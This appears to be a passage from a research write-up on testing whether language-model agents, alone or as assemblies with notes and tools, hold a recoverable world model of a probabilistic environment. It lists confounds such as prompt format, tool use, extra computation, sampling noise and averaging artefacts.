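Changing the notes would reveal more about where the information is stored than removing them would. If a door opens with probability 0.3, the tester could change the figure in the file to 0.6. A recovered probability near 0.6 would show that the policy takes the figure from the file, while one near 0.3 would suggest that the figure comes from the weights or some other store. The unit might have high regret if it relied on the false figure, but the procedure could still recover its world model. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure recovers an agent's own world model, right or wrong, if the agent would have low regret in a world that matched that model.

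### What could mislead the tester

How the assembly learns about the environment could decide the result in advance. If developers never train the weights in that environment and only the notes record what happened, the bare model has no information about it and can only guess. Its failure would not be evidence of what models learn in training.

The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that a trained model could also fail because its prompt looks unfamiliar. To avoid this, the tester could keep the layout of the notes section and leave the figures blank instead of deleting the section. All three units would also need the same command for submitting an answer, to avoid the problem with Liu's tool component. The part of the prompt about identity should stay the same too, since it can change behaviour.

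Tools can improve the recovered probabilities without adding any knowledge of the environment. Cifuentes points out that, for the goals used in the proof for hidden states, an agent needs only the transition probability and some arithmetic to work out which alternative is more likely. A unit with a calculator might therefore appear to have a better world model than one without. As a control, the tester could state the true probability in every unit's prompt. Any remaining errors would come from arithmetic or from misunderstanding the goal.

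Three copies also do more computation than one. A fair comparison would let the bare model answer several times and take a vote, producing as much text in total as the assembly does. The tester would also have to restore the notes and logs after every query, because otherwise the assembly could learn from earlier queries while the bare model could not.

The goals must refer to the environment's true state, even if the unit sees only part of it, because Cifuentes's result fails for goals about observations. If the goal were for a worker to report that the door is open, the recovered figure might describe the worker's reports instead of the door.

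Random outputs make the procedure less reliable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists recovering world models from behaviour as an open problem and notes that the known procedure for the related theorem about causal models uses unlimited exact queries. Someone testing a language model has only a limited number of sampled answers. If a unit chooses the left arm 60% of the time, 20 samples will contain a majority for the right arm about 13% of the time and a tie about 12%. With 100 samples, the wrong majority appears less than 2% of the time.

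Averaging the error over all 20 next states could make a unit look accurate when it has shown no knowledge of the environment. A unit that always picks the "at most k" alternative implies a probability close to zero for every transition. For each action, the probabilities of the 20 next states sum to 1 and so average 0.05, which means this unit's average error would also be about 0.05. If the tester averages only over the five or fewer states that can follow each action, the error rises to about 0.2 or more. Swapping which arm goes with which alternative would also reveal a unit that simply prefers one arm.
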